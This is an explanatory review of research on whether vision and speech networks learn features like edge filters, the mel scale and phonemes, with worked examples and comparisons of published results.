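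Olshausen and Field started with 192 patterns of random values and trained them on about 400,000 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, from ten landscape photographs. Nearly every pattern became a set of light and dark stripes at a single angle, occupying a small part of the patch. The patterns varied in size and were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the patterns that cells in the cortex respond to most strongly.

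Olshausen and Field also ran their program on artificial pictures. It learned single pixels from pictures of scattered bright and dark pixels, and gratings from pictures made of a few overlaid gratings. So sparsity alone doesn't produce edge filters; the pictures must also contain edges. In LeCun's slides, a closely related method similarly learned pen strokes from handwritten digits and Gabor-like filters from photographs. Convolution isn't necessary, since Olshausen and Field's program treats every patch separately, without sliding or pooling. Although they wanted to explain the cortex, their formula doesn't describe the patterns that cortical cells prefer.

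Whether a method learns edge filters from photographs depends on which statistics it uses. Principal component analysis, which uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, produces waves that fill the whole image patch. Olshausen and Field got components that looked the same when they used noise whose waves had the same strengths as those in photographs but random phases. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, explain that an edge is a place where many waves line up, and that pairwise correlations measure the strength of the waves but not their alignment.

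These results don't refute the scale-space account. A picture of scattered pixels contains no objects at different distances, so there is little reason to treat all sizes alike. Photographs do, and a learning method could pick up from them the symmetries that the theory assumes. Babaiee and colleagues connect their eight patterns with both scale-space theory and natural image statistics, but they trained and tested only on photographs, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Scale-space theory has the advantage of predicting exact proportions, including the two-to-one ratio of variances that Lindeberg found in the broad derivative patterns. But symmetry doesn't explain why the vertical derivative matches over four times as many filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny as the horizontal one, though the content of photographs might.

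### Independent components and k-means

Bell and Sejnowski looked for filters W whose outputs, u = W·x, are statistically independent across patches x. Independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation. Suppose two outputs are both 0 half the time, and otherwise each is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Their correlation is zero, but they are not independent, because whenever the first is 0, the second is too.

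Their program squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1 with y = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) and then spreads the combinations of y values as evenly as it can. Two outputs that carried the same information would cluster along a diagonal and leave most combinations unused. The rule for changing the weights is

ΔW = η · ( Id + (1 − 2y)·uᵀ ) · W,

where Id is the identity matrix. From 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, taken from four photographs of scenes such as trees and leaves, the program learned 144 filters. They were localised and mostly oriented, but nearly all of them responded to very fine detail. When Bell and Sejnowski used Olshausen's photographs, which he had filtered differently beforehand, they obtained Gabor-like patterns in several sizes like his. So the way researchers prepare the pictures also affects the filters.

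Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, got similar filters from k-means, a clustering method that engineers already used to build visual words. Here the clusters consist of patches, and c(k) is the centre, or centroid, of cluster k. The feature for a new patch x is

f(k) = max(0, m − ‖x − c(k)‖),

where m is the patch's mean distance from all the centroids, so a centroid farther away than average contributes nothing. On CIFAR-10, the centroids looked like the Gabor-like filters of sparse autoencoders, provided that Coates and colleagues first whitened the patches, which removes the correlations between pixels. A single layer of k-means features then reached 79.6% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on NORB, a collection of pictures of toys, more than any previously published system. A blog post, *low level features*, shows k-means filters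 next to the first layer of a network trained with labels on the same photographs, and its author thought they looked similar.

These methods have much in common, which makes their agreement less surprising. Bell and Sejnowski suggest that their filters resemble Olshausen and Field's because both methods produce outputs that are usually near zero and occasionally large. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and averaged 10.0 for their filters, compared with 3.7 for principal components. Strict k-means is sparser still, since it assigns each patch to exactly one centroid. All three methods also started from filtered or whitened photographs. But networks like AlexNet learn Gabor-like filters from labels without any explicit penalty on active features, so sparsity in the objective can't be the whole explanation.

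If so many objectives lead to the same filters, the filters are weak evidence of which objective a network was trained on. Suppose that 95 of 100 networks trained to name objects have oriented filters in their first layer, and so do 95 of 100 trained to compress photographs. Finding oriented filters in an unknown network would then not help a researcher tell which task it was trained on. A Gabor filter shows what one unit responds to, but not how the network uses that response.

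### Networks that learn only to combine random filters

If the explanation from convolution is right, random filters should work well. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, began with a puzzling result by Jarrett and colleagues. A network with one layer of random filters and a trained classifier reached 53% on Caltech-101, and training the filters too raised this only to 54.2%. LeCun's slides show that other parts of such a system matter far more. In one comparison, adding a step that drops the sign of each response raised accuracy from 14.5% to 50.0%.

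Saxe and colleagues explained the result for units that apply a filter f at every position in a region x, square the responses and add them up:

p(x) = Σ (f ∗ x)², summed over the positions.

They asked which input of a given total energy excites such a unit most. If the filter wraps around at the borders, p(x) is, up to a constant, the sum over all spatial frequencies of the filter's squared strength times the input's energy at that frequency. Suppose a random filter has strengths of 1, 2 and 1.5 at three frequencies, which square to 1, 4 and 2.25. One unit of energy spread evenly over the three gives 2.42, but putting it all into the second gives 4. The best input is therefore a pure sine wave at the filter's strongest frequency, whatever the filter looks like, and shifting the wave's phase doesn't change the response. Without the wrapping, a sine wave is still close to the best input,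 so a random filter in this design is already selective for frequency, as a Gabor filter is.

When Saxe and colleagues gave every position its own random filter, which removes the convolution, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points on greyscale NORB pictures and 1.5 on greyscale CIFAR-10. With convolution and random filters, their best design reached 95.2% on NORB, slightly above the 94.4% of a trained convolutional network they cite. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the best random network reached 53.2% and the best trained one 59.5%. Training improved every design they tried, though sometimes less than a better choice of filter and pooling sizes did. Convolution therefore helps explain why random filters are useful, but not why trained filters become oriented, since a network that can work with random filters has less to gain from replacing them with edge filters.

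Deeper networks can also build new filters out of random ones. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze all the spatial filters at their random starting values and trained everything else, including the pointwise layers that mix the resulting maps. For filters K(j) that run on the same map X,

Σ W(j) · ( K(j) ∗ X ) = ( Σ W(j)·K(j) ) ∗ X,

so mixing the outputs is the same as mixing the filters. For example, two filters with the weights (2, 1) and (1, 3) both add neighbouring pixels. Multiplied by −0.8 and 0.6 and added together, they become (−1, 1), which subtracts one neighbour from the other. Nine random filters of 3 by 3 weights are almost always enough to build any 3 by 3 filter.

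When Gavrikov and Keuper froze the filters of ImageNet networks at random values, networks with a pointwise layer after each spatial layer lost between 3.2 and 8.2 percentage points of accuracy. ResNet-18, which lacks those pointwise layers, lost 35.3 points. They then added a pointwise layer directly after every spatial layer in a variant of ResNet-18. With frozen random filters, the variant's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 61.3% with the added layers, to 71.3% with eight times as many random filters, and to 72.5% with 64 times as many. The unmodified network reached 72.6% with normal training.

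In experiments with filters of up to 9 by 9 weights, the performance gap between random and trained filters grew with filter size, though mixing enough random filters closed it. Training mostly changes the centre of a large filter, while random weights vary equally everywhere. As Gavrikov and Keuper added more random filters, the mixtures in the first layer came to resemble trained filters but never became as sharp.

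A network with random filters may therefore still detect edges, but only through the mixture of those filters. A researcher who looked at the individual spatial filters would see noise and might wrongly conclude that the network had no edge detectors.

### Random filters in a trained network

Babaiee and colleagues saw a collapse when they put random patterns into trained networks, which is compatible with Gavrikov and Keuper's finding because their networks could adapt to their random filters. Suppose the filters (2, 1) and (1, 3) are replaced with (1, −2) and (3, 1), but the mixing weights stay at −0.8 and 0.6. The mixture changes from (−1, 1) to (1, 2.2), so it averages neighbours instead of comparing them, and every later layer receives the wrong input. With further training, the mixing weights could move to −4/7 and −1/7, which restore (−1, 1) exactly.

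Freezing filters before training shows what a network of a given design needs, while replacing them after training shows only what one finished network depends on. Babaiee and colleagues take the collapse after replacement as strong evidence that networks converge on fundamental filters. But replacing arbitrary filters would cause the same failure in a network whose later layers had adapted to them.

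### Did vision research discard edges and SIFT?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton claimed that modern vision systems had "discarded" edges and SIFT. This is largely right about the code engineers write, since nobody programs Lowe's gradient formula, his grid of cells or his limit of 0.2 into AlexNet or ConvNeXt. But training brought back oriented differences much like those in SIFT's first step, so the claim is only partly right about what the networks compute. Studies of filters give no sign that other parts of SIFT returned, such as the search for keypoints or the rotation of each patch to its dominant direction.

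Engineers also kept the sequence of steps that convolutional networks share with SIFT-based systems, and the experiments with random filters suggest that this sequence accounts for much of the accuracy.

Networks trained on enough photographs learn edge filters without anyone supplying them, which supports Sutton in one respect. But built-in filters can still help when photographs are scarce, as the eight frozen patterns did, and some researchers design networks around fixed wavelets.

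## Do speech networks learn the mel scale?

Speech networks usually end up with many narrow filters at low frequencies and fewer, broader ones at high frequencies, as in the mel filterbank that engineers design. But several of these networks started with mel filters or others modelled on hearing, and filters that barely change during training will still resemble their starting point. The evidence that networks learn this pattern therefore depends heavily on how each experiment initialized its filters. AlexNet's edge filters don't raise this doubt, because its first layer started as random numbers.

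### Filters from discriminant analysis

In the 1990s the speech engineer Hynek Hermansky and his colleagues began to derive features from recordings, without assuming a theory of hearing. They used linear discriminant analysis, which needs slices of speech that people have labelled with phonemes. If x is the list of energies in a slice, the method looks for the weights w that maximise

J(w) = (variance of w·x between phonemes) / (variance of w·x within phonemes).

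Suppose two vowels differ on average by 6 in each of two frequency bands. Recordings of the same vowel vary independently in the two bands, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 3 in the second. If the squared difference between the vowels is used as the variance between them, the ratio of that variance to the variance within a vowel is 36 for the first band and 4 for the second. The best combination weights the bands 1 to 0.11 and has a ratio of 40, so the method relies mostly on the steadier band.

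In 1996 Avendano, van Vuuren and Hermansky used discriminant analysis to study how the energy in a band changes over time. The analysis produced filters similar to RASTA, which engineers had already designed by hand and tuned by trial and error on noisy telephone recordings of digits. RASTA weakens changes slower than about 1 Hz, such as the constant colouring of a telephone line, and changes faster than about 12 Hz.

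The mel scale concerns frequency, so the relevant test applies the method to an ordinary Fourier spectrum, whose values are equally spaced in hertz. Malayath and Hermansky (2002), in *Bark resolution from speech data*, found that the resulting weight patterns had lower resolution at high frequencies, meaning they separated neighbouring frequencies less sharply there than at low ones. This agrees with the critical bands of hearing, the ranges within which the ear groups frequencies together, which also underlie the Bark scale. Malayath and Hermansky traced the effect to the spectra of vowels, and those spectra to the physiology of speech production. Valente and Hermansky, in *Discriminant linear processing of time-frequency plane*, later repeated the analysis on about 30 hours of speech, far more than the earlier studies had used, and again found a sensitivity similar to that of human hearing.

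The mel scale may therefore suit speech recognition partly because of how people produce vowels, even though psychologists measured it on listeners. The same research found a weakness in another part of the engineers' front end, the cosines used to compute cepstral coefficients. According to *Data-driven spectral basis functions for automatic speech recognition* (2003), the cosines can at best preserve as much variance as possible, but that variance may not be what separates phonemes. In recognition experiments, weights from discriminant analysis did better.

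Discriminant analysis calculates its result directly from the labelled data, without starting filters, so the result can't be left over from a mel filterbank. However, the mel, Bark and ERB scales all give finer resolution to low frequencies, so agreement with hearing in this general sense doesn't single out the mel formula.

### From waveform to learned filterbank

A network can learn its filters together with the rest of a recogniser, as in the network version of the mel filterbank that Zeghidour's group built in 2017. In the group's later version, the output for filter k in slice n is

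F(k, n) = log( 1 + Σ g(t − 160n) · |(φ(k) ∗ x)(t)|² ), summed over the readings t,

where x is the waveform, φ(k) is the filter and g is a smoothing window. The slices have the same length and spacing as in a mel filterbank, but training adjusts the 400 weights of each φ(k) along with the rest of the network.

To compare such a filter with a mel band, researchers take the Fourier transform of its weights and find its centre frequency, the frequency at which it responds most strongly. For example, a filter whose weights repeat the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 completes a cycle every four readings, so its centre frequency is 4,000 Hz. They then sort the filters by centre frequency and plot them next to the mel curve. If the learned curve runs below the mel curve, the network has put more of its filters at low frequencies.

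For several years, recognisers with learned filters were no better than those with log-mel input. *Training neural network acoustic models on (multichannel) waveforms* (Weiss, 2015) lists attempts from 2011 onwards, none of which beat log-mel features on a large vocabulary. Sainath, Weiss and colleagues finally matched them in *Learning the speech front-end with raw waveform CLDNNs* (2015), using over 2,000 hours of speech. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words per 100 words spoken. On clean recordings it was 13.7% with learned filters and 14.0% with log-mel features, and in moderate noise it was 16.2% with either. Giving the network both inputs lowered the error rate in moderate noise to 15.7%, a relative improvement of 3%.

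The result depended on the layers above the filters. Sainath and colleagues used three recurrent layers, which carry information from one slice to the next. With only one, the waveform system had an error rate of 17.8% and the log-mel system 17.3%. In heavier noise, the learned filters did better, with an error rate of 23.5% against 24.4% for log-mel when each system had 128 filters.

Weiss thought the learned filters looked mostly like an auditory filterbank, with bandwidths that grew with frequency. But about 20 of the 40 had their centre below 1,000 Hz, compared with about 10 in his mel filterbank. When the network had more filters to train, over 80 were centred there, and some responded to a stack of harmonics at once, which no mel band does.

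However, Sainath and colleagues had started from gammatone filters, which imitate the ear's response to a click. Weiss found the learned spacing "somewhat consistent" with the ERB scale, on which engineers commonly space gammatones. With the usual ERB formula, 21.4 · log10(1 + 0.00437f), spacing 40 filters equally between 64 and 8,000 Hz puts 17 below 1,000 Hz, whereas mel spacing over the same range puts 13. Some of the learned filters' bias toward low frequencies may therefore have been present before training.

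### Random starting weights

Training from random weights removes this doubt. In *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform*, Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues (2018) trained the same front end from random weights and from Gabor filters that imitate a mel filterbank. On test recordings of people reading from the Wall Street Journal, the word error rate was 5.7% with the random start, 6.1% with the mel-like start and 6.6% with a fixed mel filterbank. On the recordings used to tune the systems, the mel-like start was slightly ahead, at 8.3% compared with 8.5%, so neither start was consistently better. Random starts had done worse in the group's 2017 experiments, where the smoothing window also started out random. The gap disappeared when the window started with a sensible shape.

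In *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition*, Zeghidour, Xu and colleagues (2018) then examined which frequencies randomly initialised filters settled on after training. They trained networks with 40 or 80 filters to output letters, using either 80 hours of Wall Street Journal speech or 1,000 hours from the Librispeech collection. The filters' centre frequencies followed nearly the same curve every time, logarithmic like the mel scale but weighted much more towards low frequencies. On the harder Librispeech test, the word error rate fell from 11.9% with mel features to 11.2% with 40 learned filters and 10.5% with 80. On the clean test, 40 learned filters made almost no difference.

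Zeghidour and colleagues concluded that the mel scale is suboptimal for speech recognition. The consistent curve is good evidence that training on speech favours low frequencies, because the random initial weights had no such bias. It is weaker evidence that the learned scale is better than the mel scale, because the learned filters also differed from mel bands in shape and the network had learned to adjust the waveform before filtering it. Showing that the spacing caused the improvement would require changing only the spacing.

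Ghahremani, Hadian and colleagues, in *Acoustic Modeling from Frequency-Domain Representations of Speech*, came closer to such a test. They trained filters on 300 hours of telephone conversations and summarised the result in a formula. If M filters cover the range up to 4,000 Hz, filter i has its centre at

1.6·10⁻¹¹ f⁴ − 7.4·10⁻⁸ f³ + 2.2·10⁻⁴ f² + 0.23 f, with f = 4,000 · i/M.

Halfway through the filterbank (f = 2,000), this gives about 1,000 Hz, while a mel scale from 0 to 4,000 Hz gives 1,114 Hz. Three quarters of the way through, the learned scale gives about 1,970 Hz and the mel scale about 2,220 Hz. The learned scale again favours low frequencies more than the mel scale does, but its values at these points are only about a tenth lower.

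Ghahremani and colleagues then built filters from this formula, froze them, and trained a new network on top. Its error rate was 14.2%, compared with 14.3% for the learned filters and 15.1% for log-mel features. But their front end also normalised the spectrum before filtering it. When they left out one part of this normalisation, the learned filters' error rate rose to 15.0%, close to the log-mel result. The new spacing may therefore account for only a small part of the improvement.

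The learned filters also differed from mel filters in width. In a mel filterbank, each triangular filter ends at the centres of its neighbours, so adding filters makes each one narrower. The learned filters stayed about the same width whether there were 40, 100 or 200 of them, and they overlapped more than mel filters. The mel widths came from a convenient geometric rule that nobody had optimised for recognition.

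### Filters that stay near their starting point

In 2021, research seemed to favour the mel scale again. *LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021) introduced a front end whose filters must be Gabor filters. Training can change only each filter's centre frequency and width, so 40 filters have 80 adjustable numbers, compared with about 16,000 for freely learned filters of the same length. The filters started on the mel scale and stayed close to it after training on a large collection of everyday sounds. The lowest centre frequency dropped from 100 to 60 Hz. Zeghidour and colleagues took the small change as a sign that the mel scale is a strong starting point, although they also noted that later researchers could not replicate the listening experiments behind the scale.

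LEAF averaged 76.9% accuracy over eight tasks, compared with 73.9% for log-mel features. Most of the gain came from replacing the logarithm, rather than from learning the filters. LEAF's replacement divides each band's energy by its recent average and then compresses the result. With an earlier version of this step, the mel filterbank and the learned filters both scored 76.4%.

If mel filters stay where they are during training, the mel scale may be nearly optimal, or training may be bad at moving filters. To tell these possibilities apart, Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn*, started LEAF's filters in four arrangements: mel, Bark, linear (equal steps in hertz) and random. If training could find the best arrangement, all four should end up with about the same one.

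They measured movement with the Jensen-Shannon distance. It treats a filter's response across frequencies as a probability distribution, with P for the response before training and Q for the response afterwards:

D(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P(i)·log2( P(i)/M(i) ) + ½ Σ Q(i)·log2( Q(i)/M(i) ) ), with M = (P + Q)/2.

The distance is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two responses no longer overlap. If a filter covers two frequency steps equally, shifting it by one step gives a distance of 0.71. If it covers four steps, the same shift gives 0.5, so the same movement in hertz produces a larger distance for narrower filters. For a bell-shaped response that keeps its width, a distance of 0.07 corresponds to a shift of about a sixth of its standard deviation, and 0.13 to just under a third.

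Anderson and colleagues trained the filters on two tasks: detecting speech in noisy recordings and identifying 397 bird species. F1 combines missed speech and false alarms into one score, where 1 is best.

| Starting arrangement | Mean distance, voice | F1, voice | Mean distance, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 73.4% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 71.6% |
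| Mel | 0.13 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.8% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 71.5% |

Linear filters, which have no basis in hearing, moved least on the voice task and scored highest on both tasks. The random filters moved furthest but still scored well below the rest on the voice task. Plots of the filterbanks looked much the same before and after training, except that the random one moved towards even spacing when trained on birdsong. A researcher who had tried only the mel start would have found mel-like filters and might have concluded that the network had learned the mel scale by itself.

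Anderson and colleagues blame the training method. They are probably right about the random start, since better positions existed and training didn't reach them. But the other three starts differ by only 0.004 in F1 on the voice task. In those cases, the later layers may work about equally well with any reasonable spacing, so moving the filters would help little. Faster learning doesn't solve the problem either. In *EfficientLEAF* (2022), Schlüter and Gutenbrunner reported that a higher learning rate for the front end allowed some of its settings to converge but made classification worse.

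Neither of Anderson's tasks is speech recognition, and learning a filterbank may not have helped with one of them. The paper describes learnable front ends as better than plain log-mel features, but on the voice task, log-mel features scored highest on a second measure, the area under the curve. This is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen speech slice a higher score than a slice without speech. Log-mel features scored 0.881, and the best learned filterbank scored 0.858.

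### Earlier results by starting point

This experiment affects how much we can conclude from the earlier findings. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner also mention two studies that adjusted triangular mel filters on a Fourier spectrum. The filters lost their triangular shape but stayed close to a mel filterbank.

| Starting point | Study | Filters after training |
|---|---|---|
| None needed | Malayath and Hermansky | Finer resolution at low frequencies, like Bark |
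| Random weights | Zeghidour and colleagues, 2018 | Roughly logarithmic, lower than mel |
| Random centre frequencies | Anderson and colleagues | Near the start for voice, more even for birds |
| Gammatone filters | Sainath and colleagues | Auditory in appearance, lower than mel |
| Mel triangles | Two studies cited by Schlüter and Gutenbrunner | Changed in shape, near mel |
| Mel-spaced Gabor filters | Zeghidour and colleagues, 2021 | Near mel, over a wider range |
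| Not stated | Ghahremani and colleagues | Slightly lower than mel, and wider |

The studies that started from the mel scale provide little evidence about whether networks would learn it on their own. The discriminant analyses and the 2018 networks with random weights provide much more, and both support a general preference for detail at low frequencies. Neither supports the exact mel formula, and the 2018 networks departed from it in a consistent direction.

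Random starts led to a common scale in 2018 but not in Anderson's experiment, probably in large part because the random filters were so different. The 2018 filters each had 400 random weights and responded a little to every frequency, so training could strengthen whichever frequencies reduced the errors. Anderson's experiment used narrow Gabor filters, and one centred at 3,000 Hz hardly responds at 500 Hz. The error signal therefore carries almost no information about whether moving there would help, and the filter can reach 500 Hz only if every small shift along the way reduces the errors. The two experiments also used different tasks, and no one has varied only the type of filter.

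### Adaptive filters and the survival of log-mel input

Some recent work gives up the idea of one best set of filters. Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*, built a front end, Ada-FE, that changes its filters while it listens, as the inner ear does. The centre frequencies stay fixed. A small network looks at the output of the previous slice, 11 milliseconds long, and sets the sharpness Q of each filter for the next one:

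Q = centre frequency / bandwidth.

A filter centered at 3,000 Hz is 2,000 Hz wide with a Q of 1.5 and 1,200 Hz wide with a Q of 2.5. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, Q falls when a band is loud and rises when it is quiet, so the filter responds more strongly and selectively to faint sounds.

Ada-FE beat LEAF on all eight datasets tested. Removing the adaptation lowered accuracy on a set of environmental sounds from 64.8% to 49.8%. The first version of Ada-FE also included a hand-written rule linking sharpness to loudness, but removing it did no harm overall. Removing a preliminary layer of fixed Gabor filters, however, lowered accuracy on 35 spoken commands from 90.9% to 80.1%. Ada-FE therefore still needs fixed filters, although they are spaced evenly in hertz rather than on the mel scale.

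These comparisons do not show that Ada-FE beats a well-trained system with mel input. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner reached 95.1% with a fixed mel filterbank on the same spoken commands, using the same type of classifier and the same number of recordings for training and testing. The best version of Ada-FE reached 92.1%. Because the two groups trained their classifiers differently, these results can't show which front end is better, but they suggest that the training schedule can matter more than the filters.

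Schlüter and Gutenbrunner found no consistent advantage for learned filters over fixed mel filters on their six tasks, but they did find a large difference in speed. On their hardware, the fixed filterbank processed about 85,000 one-second clips per second during training, compared with 250 for LEAF and about 9,300 for their own faster version. An engineer can also compute mel features once and store them, whereas learned filters change throughout training, so the engineer has to recompute their outputs each time.

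Hearing scales are also still used as starting points for learned filters. *ISAC* (2025) presents a filterbank for neural networks that follows an auditory scale at high frequencies but switches to linear spacing at low ones, because filters as narrow as the ear's lowest bands need many weights. The shorter the filters, the more of the scale has to be linear. *ISAC* justifies the auditory scale partly by earlier findings that learnable filters benefit from a starting point modelled on hearing. In Anderson's results, however, the linear start did best in both tasks.

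Zeghidour and colleagues observed in 2021 that most of the best systems for recognising speech, speakers and other sounds still took mel features as input. Inputs have since become more mixed with the arrival of large pretrained audio models. Zhang and colleagues list three that take the raw waveform (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM) and three that take spectral features (AST, SSAST and BYOL-A). All six date from 2020 to 2022, so the list shows that both kinds of input remained in use, but not which kind the leading speech recognisers of 2025 and 2026 take.

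## Do speech networks learn phonemes?

Speech engineers designed filters, and their recognisers also relied on a list of phones or phonemes drawn up by linguists. If engineers train a network on phone labels, they supply these categories, and the network only has to learn to recognise them. A self-supervised network gets recordings without labels and learns by predicting hidden stretches of sound. Any phoneme-like categories it formed would be a rediscovery, like the edge filters of vision networks.

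### Networks trained on phone labels

*Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories* (Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani, 2015) examined the units and layers of a network trained to recognise phonemes. Many units responded selectively to phonetic features, the properties linguists use to classify speech sounds. These include manner of articulation, which is how a speaker obstructs the air (completely for p, partly for s), and place of articulation, which is where the speaker obstructs it (at the lips for p and b). Units selective for one manner or place appeared in the first hidden layer, and the selectivity became more explicit in deeper layers. Units selective for the same feature responded to different examples of it, so a later layer could combine them to recognise a phoneme in many pronunciations.

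The labels explain why the network learned phonemes, but not why it grouped them by manner and place of articulation, since the labels don't indicate that /p/ is more like /b/ than like /s/. The grouping may come from the recordings, because sounds that people produce in similar ways tend to have similar spectra.

*Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks* compared networks trained with and without phoneme labels. Only those trained with labels developed phonemic invariance, responding in much the same way to all versions of a phoneme. Later networks trained without labels came much closer to learning phonemes, and the main reason seems to be a different training task.

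### How wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT form units

The two best-studied self-supervised speech networks, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, share most of their design. Seven convolutional layers turn the waveform into a sequence of slices, with one list of numbers every 20 milliseconds. The program then hides some of the slices. In HuBERT, it picks 8% at random as starting points and hides ten consecutive slices from each, which covers more than half of the recording. A transformer with 12 or more layers combines information from all the slices and makes a prediction for each hidden one.

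Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, needed something for the network to predict, and they began with a hand-designed feature. For each slice they computed the same 39 cepstral numbers that older recognisers had used, and sorted the resulting lists into 100 clusters with k-means. The cluster number served as the slice's label. For a hidden slice, the network gives cluster c the probability

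p(c) = exp( s(c)/0.1 ) / Σ exp( s(c′)/0.1 ), summed over all clusters c′,

where s(c) is the cosine similarity between the network's output and a learned list of numbers for that cluster. If there were only two clusters, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, their probabilities would be 88% and 12%. Training raises the probability of the correct cluster.

After training the network for 250,000 steps on 960 hours of audiobooks, Hsu and colleagues ran k-means again, this time with 500 clusters on the output of its sixth transformer layer. They used these clusters as labels to train a second network from new random weights for 400,000 steps. For larger versions of HuBERT, they took labels from the second network's ninth layer. Researchers call the clusters discrete units.

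In wav2vec 2.0, the units form during training. For each slice of audio, the network selects entries from a codebook, a list of vectors learned along with its other weights. It has to pick out the correct codebook vector for a hidden slice from among distractors taken from elsewhere in the audio. Using the same few entries for every slice would make this task pointless, so the error measure includes a term that rewards using many.

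### Phone purity

Researchers test whether units correspond to phones by counting how often each unit coincides with each phone. The following table shows these counts for 100 imaginary slices of speech.

| Unit | p | b | s | All slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 16 |

Phone purity is the share of slices that would get the right label if every unit stood for its most common phone. With n(i, j) for the number of slices that have phone i and unit j, and N for the number of all slices,

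phone purity = (1/N) · Σ max n(i, j), with the maximum over phones i and the sum over units j.

Unit 1 stands for p, unit 2 for b, and units 3 and 4 for s. This labels 18 + 20 + 22 + 14 = 74 of the 100 slices correctly, so the purity is 74%. Splitting s between two units doesn't lower purity, and if every slice had its own unit, purity would be 100%. Hsu and colleagues warn that purity is therefore a poor way to compare sets with different numbers of units. The reverse measure, cluster purity, takes the most common unit for each phone, so splitting s does lower it. Here it is (18 + 20 + 22)/100, or 60%.

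A third measure, phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI), is the share of the uncertainty about the phone that disappears once the unit is known:

PNMI = 1 − H(phone | unit) / H(phone),

where H is entropy. In the table, knowing the unit reduces the uncertainty from 1.57 bits to 0.90, so the PNMI is 0.425.

Hsu and colleagues report that clusters of cepstral coefficients had a phone purity of 33.5% with 100 units and 35.6% with 500. Clusters from the trained networks did far better on all three measures. Hsu and colleagues also tested how useful different sets of labels were for training. They trained a network on each set for 100,000 steps, then trained it further on ten hours of transcribed speech and measured its word error rate.

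| Source of the labels | Units | PNMI | Word errors after predicting hidden slices | Word errors after predicting visible slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepstral coefficients | 100 | 0.243 | 17.9% | 96.4% |
| Cepstral coefficients | 500 | 0.276 | 18.4% | 97.7% |
| First network, layer 6 | 500 | 0.637 | 11.9% | 23.3% |
| Second network, layer 9 | 500 | 0.704 | 10.8% | 13.8% |
| Recogniser trained on transcripts | 8,976 | 0.809 | 10.4% | 9.8% |

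The first network learned from poor labels, but its sixth layer separated phones much better than the labels did. The number of units doesn't explain this, since with 100 units for each, the PNMI was about 0.25 for cepstral coefficients and 0.57 for the sixth layer. The last two columns suggest that the improvement came from predicting the labels of hidden slices. The network only has to imitate k-means, including its mistakes, to predict the label of a visible slice, but for a hidden one it has to use the sounds before and after, which depend on what the speaker was saying.

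### Phone information from layer to layer

Karen Livescu, who had moved from pronunciation models to the study of trained networks, co-wrote the best-known analysis of where this information is located, *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) averaged a layer's output over the middle third of each phone in a set of recordings, sorted the averages into 500 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between the clusters and 39 phone labels. In the 12-layer version of wav2vec 2.0, phone information was highest around layers 6 and 7. In a 24-layer version trained on 60,000 hours of speech, it had two peaks, at layer 11 and at layers 18 and 19. The layers with the most information about words and their meanings were between these peaks.

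The earliest layers resembled the mel filterbank energies of the engineers' front end. Pasad and colleagues compared the two using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two lists of numbers that correlate most strongly. In the 24-layer versions, the score was above 0.75 out of 1 from the fourth convolutional layer to the second transformer layer. The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 became more like its first ones again, which makes sense because the network has to identify an encoding of the hidden sound itself.

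Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, extended the analysis to 11 networks. HuBERT and the similar network WavLM had their phone information in higher layers than wav2vec 2.0 did. In an untrained network with random weights, the representation hardly changed from layer to layer, so the pattern isn't a product of the architecture alone. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) reports that HuBERT's repeated clustering caused the difference between the two networks, based on a test in which HuBERT was trained on wav2vec 2.0's task of rejecting distractors.

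In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) tracked both networks during training and, at each stage, trained probes on every layer to identify 38 phonemes. After 100 steps, the best layer of either network had an F1 score of about 0.18. After 650,000 steps, counted across both of HuBERT's networks, the scores had risen to 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0. When HuBERT's two networks had each trained for the same number of steps, the best layer was the fifth in the first network and the ninth in the second.

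A probe could find the boundaries between phones with an F1 score of at least 0.65 after only 100 training steps, and the final scores were 0.76 and 0.79. A boundary is often just an abrupt change in the sound, which even an almost untrained network preserves. Information about phoneme identity, by contrast, developed mostly through training. But Tanibata and colleagues trained each network only once and used only English read aloud.

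### Where units and phonemes differ

Each unit covers a 20-millisecond slice of speech, so a 100-millisecond vowel lasts for five slices and may pass through several units. HuBERT also uses far more units (100 or 500) than English has phonemes (about 40). *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (2023) therefore treats each phone as a distribution over units and describes the units as "sub-phonemic events". On average, vowels were spread more evenly over the units than consonants were. Similar phones had similar distributions, and the broadest division separated obstruents, such as p and s, from sonorants, such as m and the vowels.

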